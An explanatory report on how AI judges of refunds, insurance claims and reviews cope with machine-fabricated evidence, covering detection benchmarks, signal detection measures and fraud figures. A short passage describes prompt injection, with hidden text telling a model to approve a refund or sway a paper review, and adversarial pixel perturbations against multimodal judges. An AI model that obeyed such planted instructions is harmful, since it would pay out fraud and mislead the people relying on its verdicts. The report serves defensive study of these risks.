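# How Well AI Judges and Reviewers Withstand Machine-Fabricated Evidence

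## How AI judges weigh evidence and how a forgery misleads them

AI models now help decide refunds, insurance claims, peer reviews, fact-checks and exam grades, and they grade the work of other AI models. An AI adjudicator, or AI judge, is a model whose verdict, score or triage decision determines or influences the outcome of such a case. Most AI judges receive only the evidence that an interested party submits. Generative AI has made false photographs, documents, recordings and reports easy to produce, so some of these submissions contain fabricated evidence, meaning material that a machine has made or altered to back a false or unsupported factual claim.

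A refund request illustrates most of the problem. A customer tells an online shop that a mug arrived broken and attaches a photo showing the handle snapped off. A multimodal model (a language model that takes images as well as text) uses the complaint and photo to decide whether to pay. The customer wants the money and is also the only source of information about the mug. Suppose the mug is intact and the customer used an image generator to add the damage. The model can't inspect the mug, so it must decide from a real order number, a reasonable complaint and a sharp photo, all consistent with one another.

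Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, a study of synthetic photographs as legal evidence, point out that people who decide such cases also rarely have access to the physical object. They must infer liability from pictures and a short account, often in a hurry. The shop could ask for the mug back, but return shipping on a cheap item can cost as much as the check would save. It could also ask for more pictures. Modern Retail (2026) describes a merchant whose team asked for a video of some damage. The customer replied that there had been glass in the box and that they had thrown it in the trash, as an honest customer might well have done.

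According to Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, fraudsters can generate other evidence besides the photo, such as carrier documents, delivery screenshots, chats in which the merchant seems to approve the refund, and complaints worded to fit the shop's return policy. A model that checks one item against another may therefore be comparing two forgeries.

### Where AI decides, and how much a person checks

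Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who had handled refund disputes for merchants, for platforms or, in one case, for both. Many Chinese shopping platforms allow "refund only" claims, in which the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods. Software approves a request if it meets set criteria, such as a price below a threshold or certain keywords in the complaint. This process depends on the buyer's photo showing the true state of the item. One platform worker said that refund-only appeals of up to 20 yuan, about three dollars, are approved more or less directly and that the platform books them as an internal loss. A merchant said that an account in good standing gets its first few refunds without question.

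A refund rule based only on a price threshold doesn't use evidence, so it is too crude to count as an AI judge. But chatbots also handle disputes and classify the photos that buyers send, and the order of the steps matters more than how sophisticated any one of them is. According to a platform worker, the AI makes its offers first, and a person takes over only if the customer rejects them all. A customer whose forged photo wins a full refund on the first attempt has no reason to reject the offer, so no person sees the most successful frauds.

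Practices vary, and the interviews can't show how common each one is. More than half of the platform workers had experience at a single company, Pinduoduo. One worker thought that refund-only claims generally should not be approved automatically, because such a claim is itself a warning sign. Others described checking the software's fraud flags by hand before contacting a customer, or calling in two colleagues when the sum was large.

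Outside China, Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes how widely businesses now accept photos in place of originals. Banks accept photos of checks, employers reimburse expenses based on photos of receipts, and insurers pay claims based on photos of damaged cars and houses. The note does not report how many of these decisions AI models make, but it shows that the evidence is already in a form that a model can process.

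AI judges also evaluate material unrelated to consumers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes multimodal models that score generated images for quality and check them against safety policies. Those scores can feed public rankings, moderation filters and the training of other models. The party with a stake in the score may be a company that wants a higher place on a leaderboard.

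### Two ways for a forgery to succeed

A judge has to authenticate the photo of the mug and weigh it. Authenticating it means deciding whether it is a photograph of this mug in its present state, as the customer says. Weighing it means deciding how much it should affect the verdict. A forgery can mislead the judge in either task.

Authentication fails when the judge accepts a forged item as genuine. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that dispute chatbots often classify an AI-generated image as an ordinary quality problem with the goods. The chatbot correctly identifies the defect shown but does not detect that the image is fake.

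An AI judge weighs evidence badly when it lets an item decide the case although nobody has checked it or there is already reason to doubt it. A merchant in the same interviews complained that the system finds a quality issue "based on simple descriptions" and refunds at once. A customer hardly needs to forge a photo for that system, since an unsupported sentence is enough to get a refund.

A buyer can win a refund even after the seller has noticed that the photo evidence looks suspect. In *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, 肖 (2026) describes a buyer who complained about a garment's size and agreed to cut it up in exchange for a refund. In the photo the buyer sent, the cut was a neat sawtooth line and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. The seller ran the photo through an AI tool, which indicated that it might be a composite. When the seller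 pointed out the oddities, the buyer dropped the claim. The next day the buyer filed it again and asked the platform to step in. The seller refused the refund, but the platform paid it anyway. It is unclear whether software or a person made that decision, and how much of the seller's case reached the decision-maker.

A better detector helps with failures of authentication. Failures of weighing need a different repair, such as a rule that no photo by itself can release more than a certain sum, which works even if no one ever recognises a fake. In the same newspaper report, the law professor Wu Shenkuo proposes something similar. Software would make the first decision on small, ordinary claims, while a person would handle large orders, new accounts and frequent refunders, comparing the buyer's photo with the seller's packing video, the original product pictures and the shipping records.

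A little probability shows why weighing can go wrong even when a photo looks perfectly innocent. By Bayes' rule, a photo should multiply the odds that the mug is broken by this ratio:

P(photo | mug broken) ÷ P(photo | mug whole)

Suppose, using invented figures to show the direction of the effect, that 95 in 100 customers with a broken mug send a convincing photo of it, while only 5 in 100 dishonest customers do, because faking one is laborious. The photo is strong evidence, since an honest customer is 19 times as likely as a dishonest one to send it. If image generators let 95 in 100 dishonest customers send a convincing photo too, that ratio falls to 1, and the photo alone no longer helps the judge tell honest claims from dishonest ones. The weight a photo deserves depends on how easily a liar could have produced it, so a model that still gives photos the weight they deserved some years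 ago will make mistakes even if it reads every photo correctly.

### Hidden instructions and altered pixels

Researchers have studied two other ways to mislead an AI judge, and both differ from fabricated evidence in what they attack.

In prompt injection, the submitter hides an instruction to the model inside the material under review. For example, a customer might submit a photo with tiny, pale text at its edge telling the model to approve a refund. Some authors have hidden similar instructions in scientific papers to sway AI reviewers. The attack works if the model obeys text it was only supposed to assess.

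Adversarial perturbation alters the input by optimisation. In Wang and colleagues' version, the attacker adds a change δ to an image v, searching for the δ that gets the highest score from the judge without moving any pixel value by more than a small limit ε. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model's score goes up because the change exploits how the model turns pixels into a judgment.

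A fabricated photo of a broken mug can mislead an AI judge without hidden instructions or pixels tuned to a particular model. The model correctly concludes that the picture shows a mug with its handle off, but the picture doesn't record a real event. Even a model that ignored every hidden instruction, resisted every perturbation and described each image without error would still approve a refund for the mug. A fair rough test for telling these attacks apart is whether they would also fool a careful human clerk. The fabricated photo might, but hidden instructions and altered pixels are aimed at the machine and would not.

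Strictly following procedure does not protect against forgery either. *trajectory-judge* (2026) studies LLM judges, which are large language models that grade the output of other AI models. One of its test cases is an AI agent that handles refunds for an online retailer. The agent must follow eight rules: verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility before moving money, refund exactly the authorised amount, escalate if the customer is not eligible, use only information from its task or from earlier steps, and tell the customer only what its observations support. The LLM judge that reviews the agent's work receives the same list. None of the rules requires checking whether what the customer submitted is true. If eligibility depended on a photo, the agent could issue a refund based on a forged one, and the judge could approve it, even though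 the agent had followed every rule.

### Measuring how well a judge tells real from fabricated

Measuring authentication requires items already known to be genuine or fake, and these are hard to obtain. *CyberJurors* (2026) builds a test of automated verdicts in e-commerce disputes from transaction logs and from the chats, images and videos that buyer and seller submit in turn. It uses the verdict of 17 jurors as the ground truth for each case. Its scores therefore measure agreement with people rather than resistance to forgery. A model that always agreed with the jurors would get full marks, even if a forged picture had misled them.

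Two proportions describe the result of such a test. The detection rate, H, is the share of fabricated items that the judge flags as fabricated. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that it flags. Both are necessary because a judge that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every genuine item.

Accuracy, the percentage of all items that the judge gets right, can be badly misleading. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on how people detect lies, explains that when true and false items are unequal in number, accuracy does not separate the ability to tell them apart from a general leaning toward one answer. If 20 of 1,000 refund photos are fabricated, a judge that accepts all 1,000 is right 98% of the time but detects none of the fabrications.

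Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability from the leaning. It supposes that every item produces some internal reading of how fabricated it seems. Readings for genuine items form one bell curve and readings for fabricated items form another, of the same width but further up the scale, and the curves overlap. The judge sets a bar somewhere on the scale and flags whatever lands above it. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. With "fabricated" as the signal to detect, the formulas are:

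d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. A d′ of zero means the judge can't tell the classes apart. A positive c means the judge leans toward calling things genuine. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, which treats the lie as the signal, calls this leaning a truth bias.

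Take a judge that flags 60% of fabricated photos and 5% of genuine ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ comes to about 1.90 and c to about 0.70. This judge separates the two kinds of photo fairly well but is slow to accuse. Its low detection rate comes partly from where it sets the bar, as a comparison with an equally discerning judge that puts the bar at the midpoint makes plain:

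| | Slow to accuse | Bar at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (H) | 60% | 83% |
| False alarm rate (F) | 5% | 17% |
| d′ | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| c | 0.70 | 0 |
| Caught, out of 20 fabricated photos | 12 | about 17 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of 980 genuine photos | 49 | about 168 |

Lowering the threshold for flagging a customer catches about five more frauds but also flags about 119 more honest customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which d′ and c don't measure. Even the cautious judge is wrong about 49 of the 61 people it flags, because honest customers greatly outnumber dishonest ones.

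In the example, 95% of genuine photos pass the check, and so do 40% of fabricated ones. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a photo is genuine by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. That is some evidence, but much less than the bare phrase "no signs of manipulation" would suggest to a claims handler.

The formulas fail when a judge never raises a false alarm, because z(0) is minus infinity, and researchers correct for this in different ways. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* replaces a rate of 0 with 0.01. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience study, uses a log-linear correction, which adds one half to the count of false alarms and one to the number of genuine items. For a judge that flags none of 200 genuine photos, the two corrections give d′ values almost half a point apart, so small differences between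 published values may mean little.

Both numbers measure only authentication. A judge might flag the photo of the mug as probably fabricated and still approve the refund because the complaint sounded reasonable, and a detection test would count that as a success. To catch a failure of weighing, a tester also has to check the final verdict.

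## AI models tested on real and generated photographs of damage

Whether an AI judge accepts a fabricated photo of a broken mug depends heavily on which program made the photo. Tan and colleagues measured this effect with a test set called SLED-1400. They collected 200 genuine photographs, 20 in each of ten categories common in consumer disputes and insurance claims, such as spoiled food, damaged cars and receipts. To make the set resemble what claimants send, they kept blurred and badly framed pictures and left out studio shots. OpenAI's GPT-4o then described each photo in words, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. The researchers used all 1,200 fakes, including the unconvincing ones.

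The researchers recruited 136 adults without forensic training, warned them that some images might be AI-generated, and showed each person ten genuine images and ten fakes. Participants labelled each image "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Four multimodal models answered the same questions about all 1,400 images: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, and Qwen3-VL-235B from Alibaba.

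### What people and models got wrong

When people gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8% of the time, accepting 34.6% of the fakes and rejecting 35.8% of the genuine photos. The models never called a genuine photo synthetic in 800 verdicts, but they missed more than half of the fakes. They caught an average of only 5.9% of the images from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect.

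| Fakes caught, by generator | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 40.3% |
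| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| **All fakes caught** | 65.4% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 44.1% |
| **Genuine photos flagged** | 35.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 64.8% | 63.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 52.1% |

Participants flagged 48.5% of the fakes from the hardest generator and 35.8% of the genuine photos, so they were somewhat better at telling the two apart than guessing would be, with a d′ of only about 0.33. Tan and colleagues treat the 48.5% as no better than a coin toss, but it is fairer to compare it with the 35.8% than with 50%.

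A model's verdict of "real" is weak evidence against a strong generator. If the alternative is a Gemini-3-Pro-Image fake, that verdict from an average model multiplies the odds that the photo is genuine by only about 1.06. A verdict of "synthetic" appears far more informative because none of the 200 genuine photos received one, but that result is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. If 1,000 insurance claims included 20 fakes from the generator that is hardest to detect, that rate would mean up to 15 false accusations among the 980 honest customers, while the average model would catch about one fake.

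People's mistakes also varied with the kind of evidence:

| Category | Genuine photos rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% |
| Environmental damage | 38.6% | 27.6% |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| Food spoilage | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Plant damage | 35.7% | 37.4% |
| Clothing defects | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| Electronics damage | 31.2% | 43.1% |
| Delivery scenes | 29.3% | 36.9% |
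| Household damage | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| Product defects | 27.5% | 35.1% |

People rejected about half of the genuine receipts. In their written reasons, they cited creases, warping and crooked alignment, which are all normal on thermal paper. Telling staff to look harder for odd text would probably not help, since participants were already doing so. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, did best on receipts, judging 90.0% correctly compared with 60.8% for people. Participants' slower answers were less accurate. They were right on 72.0% of their fastest fifth of answers and 60.6% of their slowest fifth, presumably because they spent longer on the hard images.

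### Scores below 50% and misplaced confidence

GPT-5.1's overall accuracy was 41.9%, lower than guessing would give, because it strongly leaned toward calling images real and six out of seven were fake. A model that called every image real would score only 14%. GPT-5.1 identified every genuine photo correctly and about a third of the fakes. With the same error rates on equal numbers of each, it would score 66%. The decision criterion c, which is positive when a judge leans toward answering "real", is between 1.3 and 1.6 for the four models and about zero for people, after a log-linear correction.

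People's accuracy generally rose with their confidence, from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7. For the models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 but only 29% at level 7, and Qwen3-VL fell from 66% at level 6 to 21% at level 7. The models chose the top two levels for nearly all their answers, and only GPT-5.1 answered "unsure", nine times in 1,400.

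The imbalance in the test set also explains much of this. No model flagged a genuine photo, so every error was a fake that the model had called real. This means that 71% of GPT-5.1's most confident answers were "real" verdicts on fakes. If nearly all claimants were honest, the same confident verdicts would usually be right, but only because most of the photos would be genuine.

Tan and colleagues argue that the models can tell the images apart better than their verdicts suggest. They combined each verdict with its confidence rating into one suspicion score and measured how often a fake scored higher than a genuine photo. This measure, the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it does not depend on the threshold for calling an image fake. It was 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 69% for people. The argument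 holds best for GPT-5.1, whose verdicts alone would give 66%. The confidence ratings add only one or two points to the AUC from verdicts alone for the two Gemini models, and lower it by about five for Qwen3-VL. Using stated confidence to change the threshold would therefore do little for three of the four models.

### How far the errors overlap

The models tended to fail on the same images. Tan and colleagues correlated each pair of judges' right and wrong answers, image by image, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.84 for pairs of models, but only between 0.26 and 0.34 for people paired with any one model. The same 38.8% of the fakes fooled all four models. The researchers calculate that this figure would have been only 9.9% if the models' errors were independent.

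That calculation overstates how alike the models are. It uses the same 44% chance of detection for every fake, but the average rate ranged from 6% to 98% depending on the generator. The rates in the table imply that all four models would still have missed about 29% of the fakes if their errors had been independent within each generator's output. Most of the overlap arises because every model struggles to detect fakes from the same generators. Insurers are still at risk, since a forger can choose the generator. Even with independent errors, all four models would have missed about 78% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes.

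The low correlation between people and models is partly noise, because each image received only two or three definite human answers on average. But people and models also gave different reasons. One participant rejected a fake photo of burnt toast with freshly diced raw tomatoes because nobody would serve the two together. All four models called it real with confidence 6 or 7, and GPT-5.1 cited natural textures and lighting. Stock phrases like these, which would fit almost any photo, made up 96% of GPT-5.1's reasons for answering "real" and 14% of people's. People and models both got the same 15.2% of images wrong, so even combining their visual judgments would not reliably catch every fake.

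### Detectors built for the job

Tan and colleagues also tested three detectors trained only to recognise generated images. UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 fakes, CNNDetect caught 1.2% and the third caught 9.2%. All three did worse than the general models, but CNNDetect dates from 2020 and UnivFD from 2023, long before the generators in the test.

A wider comparison puts some dedicated detectors well ahead. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 systems on the same 100 images: five commercial detection services, seven general models and 24 open-source detectors. The 79 fakes include face swaps, talking avatars, stills from generated video and a few edited photos. A selection of the results:

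| System | Kind | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged, of 21 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 3 | 97.9% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 2 | 89.0% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 0 | 92.3% |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4% | 0 | 90.0% |
| Gemini | General | 51.9% | 1 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 35.4% | 0 | 79.1% |
| GPT | General | 22.8% | 2 | 62.1% |
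| GLM-5.2 | General | 89.9% | 21 | 47.0% |
| DRCT | Open-source | 35.4% | 2 | 86.6% |

TruthScan and Hive ranked fakes above genuine images about as reliably as Reality Defender did, but caught fewer than half as many fakes because their scores seldom crossed 50%, the threshold at which the test counted an image as fake. A buyer could lower the threshold to catch more fakes, but would also get some more false alarms. GLM-5.2, by contrast, caught nine in ten fakes by calling nearly every image fake, including all 21 genuine ones.

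Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system only once, on so few genuine images that one extra false alarm raises a system's false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. Also, 78 of the 100 images were tiny, at no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The gap between the two leading services and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the services' exact rates on claim photos could be quite different.

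High scores for newer open detectors also warrant caution. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, built simple detectors on recent image encoders, the parts of a model that turn pictures into numbers. Their best detector averaged 98.5% balanced accuracy (the mean of the scores on genuine and fake images) across nine collections of online images. The collections include output from older generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

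Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, found that such results don't carry over to fakes that people have circulated. They gathered 600 generated or edited images, many of which had served as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photos of similar subjects. A detector built on Perception Encoder, one of the encoders Cai and colleagues used, averaged 95.0% on eight older collections but only 60.6% on the new images. All ten conventional image detectors tested did worse on the new images than on the older collections.

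General models did best in this test. Eight of them, including models released in 2026, caught an average of 51.9% of the fakes and flagged 5.6% of the genuine photos. The conventional detectors caught 27.6% and flagged 11.6%. Six multimodal models specialised for forensic work caught 38.7% but raised the most false alarms, flagging 17.8% of the genuine photos. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best balance, catching 60.0% of the fakes and flagging 1.6% of the genuine photos. GPT-5.6-sol caught 40.5% and flagged 1.7%. The newer models still tend to label photos as real, though less strongly than the four in SLED-1400. Yu and colleagues did not test the commercial services that led VendorBench-100, so the two tests don't show which kind of system is better.

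Some of the general models' success came from clues that a refund photo would lack. Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes both as whole social media posts and as cropped pictures. Cropping lowered the general models' detection rate by 12.8 percentage points on average and raised the conventional detectors' rate by 5.0. GPT-5.6-sol rejected one post because it had the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the picture once the watermark was gone. Another model, Kimi-K3, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the real fire, whereas no public record would show whether a customer's mug is broken.

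### Photographs with only the damage added

The generators in SLED-1400 made every fake from a written description. A customer with an intact mug can more easily photograph it and ask an image editor to make the handle look broken off. The mug and the kitchen table remain recognisably the customer's own. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues about fakes with this sort of local damage, including mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and snapped phone cases.

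Older forgery detectors look for the seam where someone has pasted or repainted part of a picture. AI editors that follow written instructions regenerate the whole image, which removes most of those seams. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on 1,950 photos altered by Nano-Banana, a Google editor, and 1,950 genuine ones. None exceeded an AUC of 58%, barely better than guessing. General models did no better. The best, Qwen3-VL-8B, flagged 52.1% of the edited photos but also 44.2% of the genuine ones. These general models were all fairly small and open, so the test doesn't show how the largest commercial models would do.

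Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 edited images paired with their originals. For 17 of the pairs, most systems accepted both versions. One edit came from a real dispute, in which someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photo and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. No system, including the large commercial models, accepted the original and rejected the edit. Twenty pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but the results agree with those of the larger test.

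Training on edited photos greatly raises detectors' scores, but partly because the detectors learn traces that a particular editor leaves outside the visible edit, which limits their use. After Nguyen and colleagues trained a forgery detector called MVSS-Net on Nano-Banana's edits, it separated new ones from genuine photos perfectly, but its AUC was 69% when a different editor applied the same instructions to the same photos. To find out what the detector had learned, the researchers restored the original pixels wherever Nano-Banana had visibly changed the picture. The detector still told these images from the source photos with an AUC of 98.5%. When they instead pasted only the edited patch into the untouched photo, the AUC was 92.1%. A second detector, TruFor, showed a larger gap between the two tests, with AUCs of 82.4% and 71.9%.

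Both detectors responded mainly to a faint trace that Nano-Banana leaves across the whole image. The trace may be the tool's invisible watermark or a by-product of regenerating the image, but the researchers could not tell which. In a claims department, such a detector might flag an honest customer who brightened a photo of a broken mug with Nano-Banana, and it would often miss a forger who used a different editing tool.

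In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a small multimodal model for finding and outlining the altered region. The model beat four earlier systems at detecting edits in four image collections. But they had also trained it on images from those collections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect edits made by an unfamiliar editor.

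### What the models were asked

SLED-1400's instructions described each model as an expert at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones and asked for a verdict. A claims model usually has a different job. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes a system in which a vision model estimates the physical damage and the insurer's cost and coverage calculations turn that estimate into a payment. None of those steps checks whether the picture is genuine, so a model that precisely outlined a forged dent would have done its job well. SLED-1400's detection rates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well such a model would detect forgeries, although the study did not test models without a prompt to be suspicious.

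The wording of a prompt can also affect how readily a model calls an image fake. *Mirage* (Sharma, Garg and Toshniwal, 2025) tested a small Qwen model on fakes with no visible flaws. The model caught 15.5% of them when asked for a plain verdict and 5.2% when asked to reason step by step, while its false alarm rate fell from 3.1% to 1.2%. Both rates may have fallen because step-by-step reasoning made the model less likely to call any image fake. SLED-1400's instructions didn't include how common fakes were or which mistake would be worse, so adding this information might have led models to flag more images.

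A different prompt might not have produced better results on SLED-1400. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on crisis videos with three sets of instructions and found that results varied with the wording. But on generated clips that had fooled all five human reviewers, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 54.7% under one set and 54.5% under another. Most general models in VendorBench-100 and WildAIGC-Bench, which used different instructions from SLED-1400, also leaned toward "real" and flagged few genuine photos as generated.

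The subject of the picture may also matter. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six general models detected on average 50.4% of the faces generated by Gemini 3, while the SLED-1400 models detected 5.9% of the damage photos generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The models and instructions differed too, so the gap has no single clear cause.

A claims model can make mistakes even without a forged picture. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) tests models that write reports on damaged cars. When a model received only the user's account of the incident and no photo, it still described damage.

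## Insurance claims and refund requests

How much a forger can gain from a photo depends on who checks the claim between the upload and the payment. Travelers (2026), a large American insurer, describes an AI Claim Assistant that can take motor claims by phone. The voice system, built on OpenAI's models, explains the policy, helps the caller decide whether to file and submits the claim. The customer then goes online to upload photos, start an appraisal, book a repair and reserve a rental car, and can ask for a human specialist at any point. OpenAI (2026), which supplied the model and has an interest in the figure, reports that 85–90% of customers who use the assistant finish filing their claim through it. The figure covers only filing and does not show how many claims AI approved.

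Neither announcement explains who or what works out the payment from the photos. In a fully automated process, a vision model can estimate the damage and the insurer's software can calculate the payment. Otherwise, an appraiser or claims handler does part of the work.

| Step in a motor claim | Does software decide alone? | Who could notice a false photo? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the accident | Yes, unless the caller asks for a person | Nobody, as there is no photo yet |
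| Uploading photos | Yes, if the insurer runs an automatic detector | The detector |
| Estimating the damage | Yes, on the automated route | An appraiser, if one looks |
| Repairing the car | No | The mechanic, who sees the car |
| Paying | Yes, on the automated route | A claims handler, if one looks |

Motor insurers often send customers to a particular garage, where the mechanic's inspection is the main obstacle to claiming for invented damage. Home and travel insurers sometimes need only an uploaded photo or receipt, Niels van der Laan, a partner at the consultancy Milliman, told the Dutch Association of Insurers. A motor insurer that pays cash based on photos also goes without the mechanic's inspection.

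Van der Laan also describes a forgery that a garage would not expose. The owner of a badly damaged car edits a photo to make the car look undamaged, uses it to buy comprehensive cover, and later claims for the old damage. The mechanic then finds the damage listed in the claim. Van der Laan thinks this may be the greater risk in the Dutch market.

The best-known figures on automatic payment come from insurers speaking to investors. According to Carrier Management (2026), Travelers chief executive Alan Schnitzer said that more than half of the company's claims now qualify for straight-through processing and that customers use it about two-thirds of the time. The term usually means that software handles a claim from filing to payment with little or no work by staff. Together, the two shares imply that at least a third of Travelers' claims are processed this way, or roughly 500,000 a year at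 its 2025 volume of 1.5 million. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* gives a higher share for Lemonade, an insurer that sells mainly through its app, with over 50% of claims automated and more than 50% paid instantly.

Both companies present automation as a reason to buy their shares. Their percentages cover many kinds of claims, some of which may not depend on a customer's photo, so they don't show how often AI judges photographic evidence alone. Other insurers seem to be further behind. PwC's *The road to resolution* describes most motor insurers as still relying heavily on manual processes, although PwC sells advice on replacing those processes. In a survey that American regulators released in 2022, 70% of car insurers reported using AI or machine learning in claims, according to Mondaq (2022), but those uses could range from sorting documents to approving payments.

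### The shorter route to a refund

An online refund involves fewer steps. According to Practical Ecommerce, an employee usually looks at the photo, reads the shopper's description, checks the delivery information and approves the refund. The delivery record normally comes from the carrier rather than the customer, but it shows that a parcel arrived, not whether the item inside was intact.

Software can perform all of these steps, including the approval. A Chinese platform worker described a process to Zhang and colleagues in which a person stepped in only if the customer rejected the software's offers. When the customer keeps the goods, nobody at the shop handles them again, so no one inspects them as the mechanic would.

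### Detected fraud and paid fraud

Insurers can't directly count the fraudulent claims they miss and pay, so a rise in detected fraud may come from more attempts, better detection or both.

Aviva, one of Britain's largest insurers, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 each (Aviva, 2026). The total covers all suspected claims fraud, including staged collisions and exaggerated injuries. For the first time, it also includes the Direct Line brands, which Aviva acquired in July 2025. Aviva reports a growing number of claims that use AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no separate count.

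Aviva had reported over 12,700 suspect claims worth £127 million for 2024, according to Araullo's *Aviva flags sharp rise in fraudulent insurance claims*. The number therefore rose by about 45% and the value by about 83%, but the acquisition of Direct Line accounts for an unknown part of both increases. Excluding Direct Line, the value of the motor fraud that Aviva detected rose by 39%, and home insurance fraud rose by 15%.

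Aviva attributes the motor increase to more high-value attempts to inflate claims, as fraudsters move from staged collisions to exaggerated damage, repair costs and injuries. Image editors suit this kind of fraud because a claimant can photograph a real car after a real accident and enlarge the dent. But Aviva's figures don't show how much of the increase involved edited pictures, and fraudsters can inflate repair bills and hire charges without them.

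Estimates from companies that sell fraud detection are even harder to interpret. Forter, one such company, reported a 15% rise in AI-doctored refund claims (Gülen, 2025, *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests*). Without the starting number, that could mean a few more cases or many thousands, and the figure does not show how many of the claims succeeded.

Larger loss estimates often have little to do with AI. Hever (2026), in *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, opens by saying that American insurers lose roughly $308 billion a year to fraud. Araullo (2026), in *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud*, traces an estimate of $308.6 billion to a 2022 study by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud. That estimate covers all insurance fraud and predates the image generators that worry insurers now.

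Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024) covers 200 British claims handlers questioned for Sprout.ai, which sells claims automation. Of these, 64% suspected that AI had altered documents in 5% to 10% of cases, and 93% believed that fraudsters concentrated on claims of £501 to £1,000, which may be approved more readily. These figures record suspicions, and the handlers can't know the value of the frauds they missed.

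An insurer could estimate how much fraud it pays for by inspecting the car, house or goods in a random sample of paid claims. Aviva's total and the handlers' suspicions cannot replace such an audit.

### What claims staff and customers told Verisk

Verisk, which sells anti-fraud tools to insurers, based its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) on two American surveys from December 2025 and January 2026, one of 1,000 consumers and the other of 300 claims professionals at manager level or above. Of the professionals, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation, and 66% believed that fraud using digital media goes undetected often or very often. The 99% figure includes anyone who has seen even one case, so it doesn't show that such cases are common.

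Among consumers, 36% said they might well make a minor edit to support a claim, even against the insurer's rules. The share was 55% in Generation Z and 12% among baby boomers. Far fewer consumers approved of serious deception, with 15% finding it acceptable to exaggerate damage in a photo and 13% to create a photo of damage that never happened. The share who accept cropping out unrelated background is 39% in Verisk's study but 49% in its press release, *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026).

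Many submissions seem to reach payment without a person checking them for signs of editing. Only 44% of the professionals reported relying on manual review to detect digital media fraud, and half of those, about 22% of the whole sample, required it for every submission. More of them, 65%, reported using automated tools from outside vendors.

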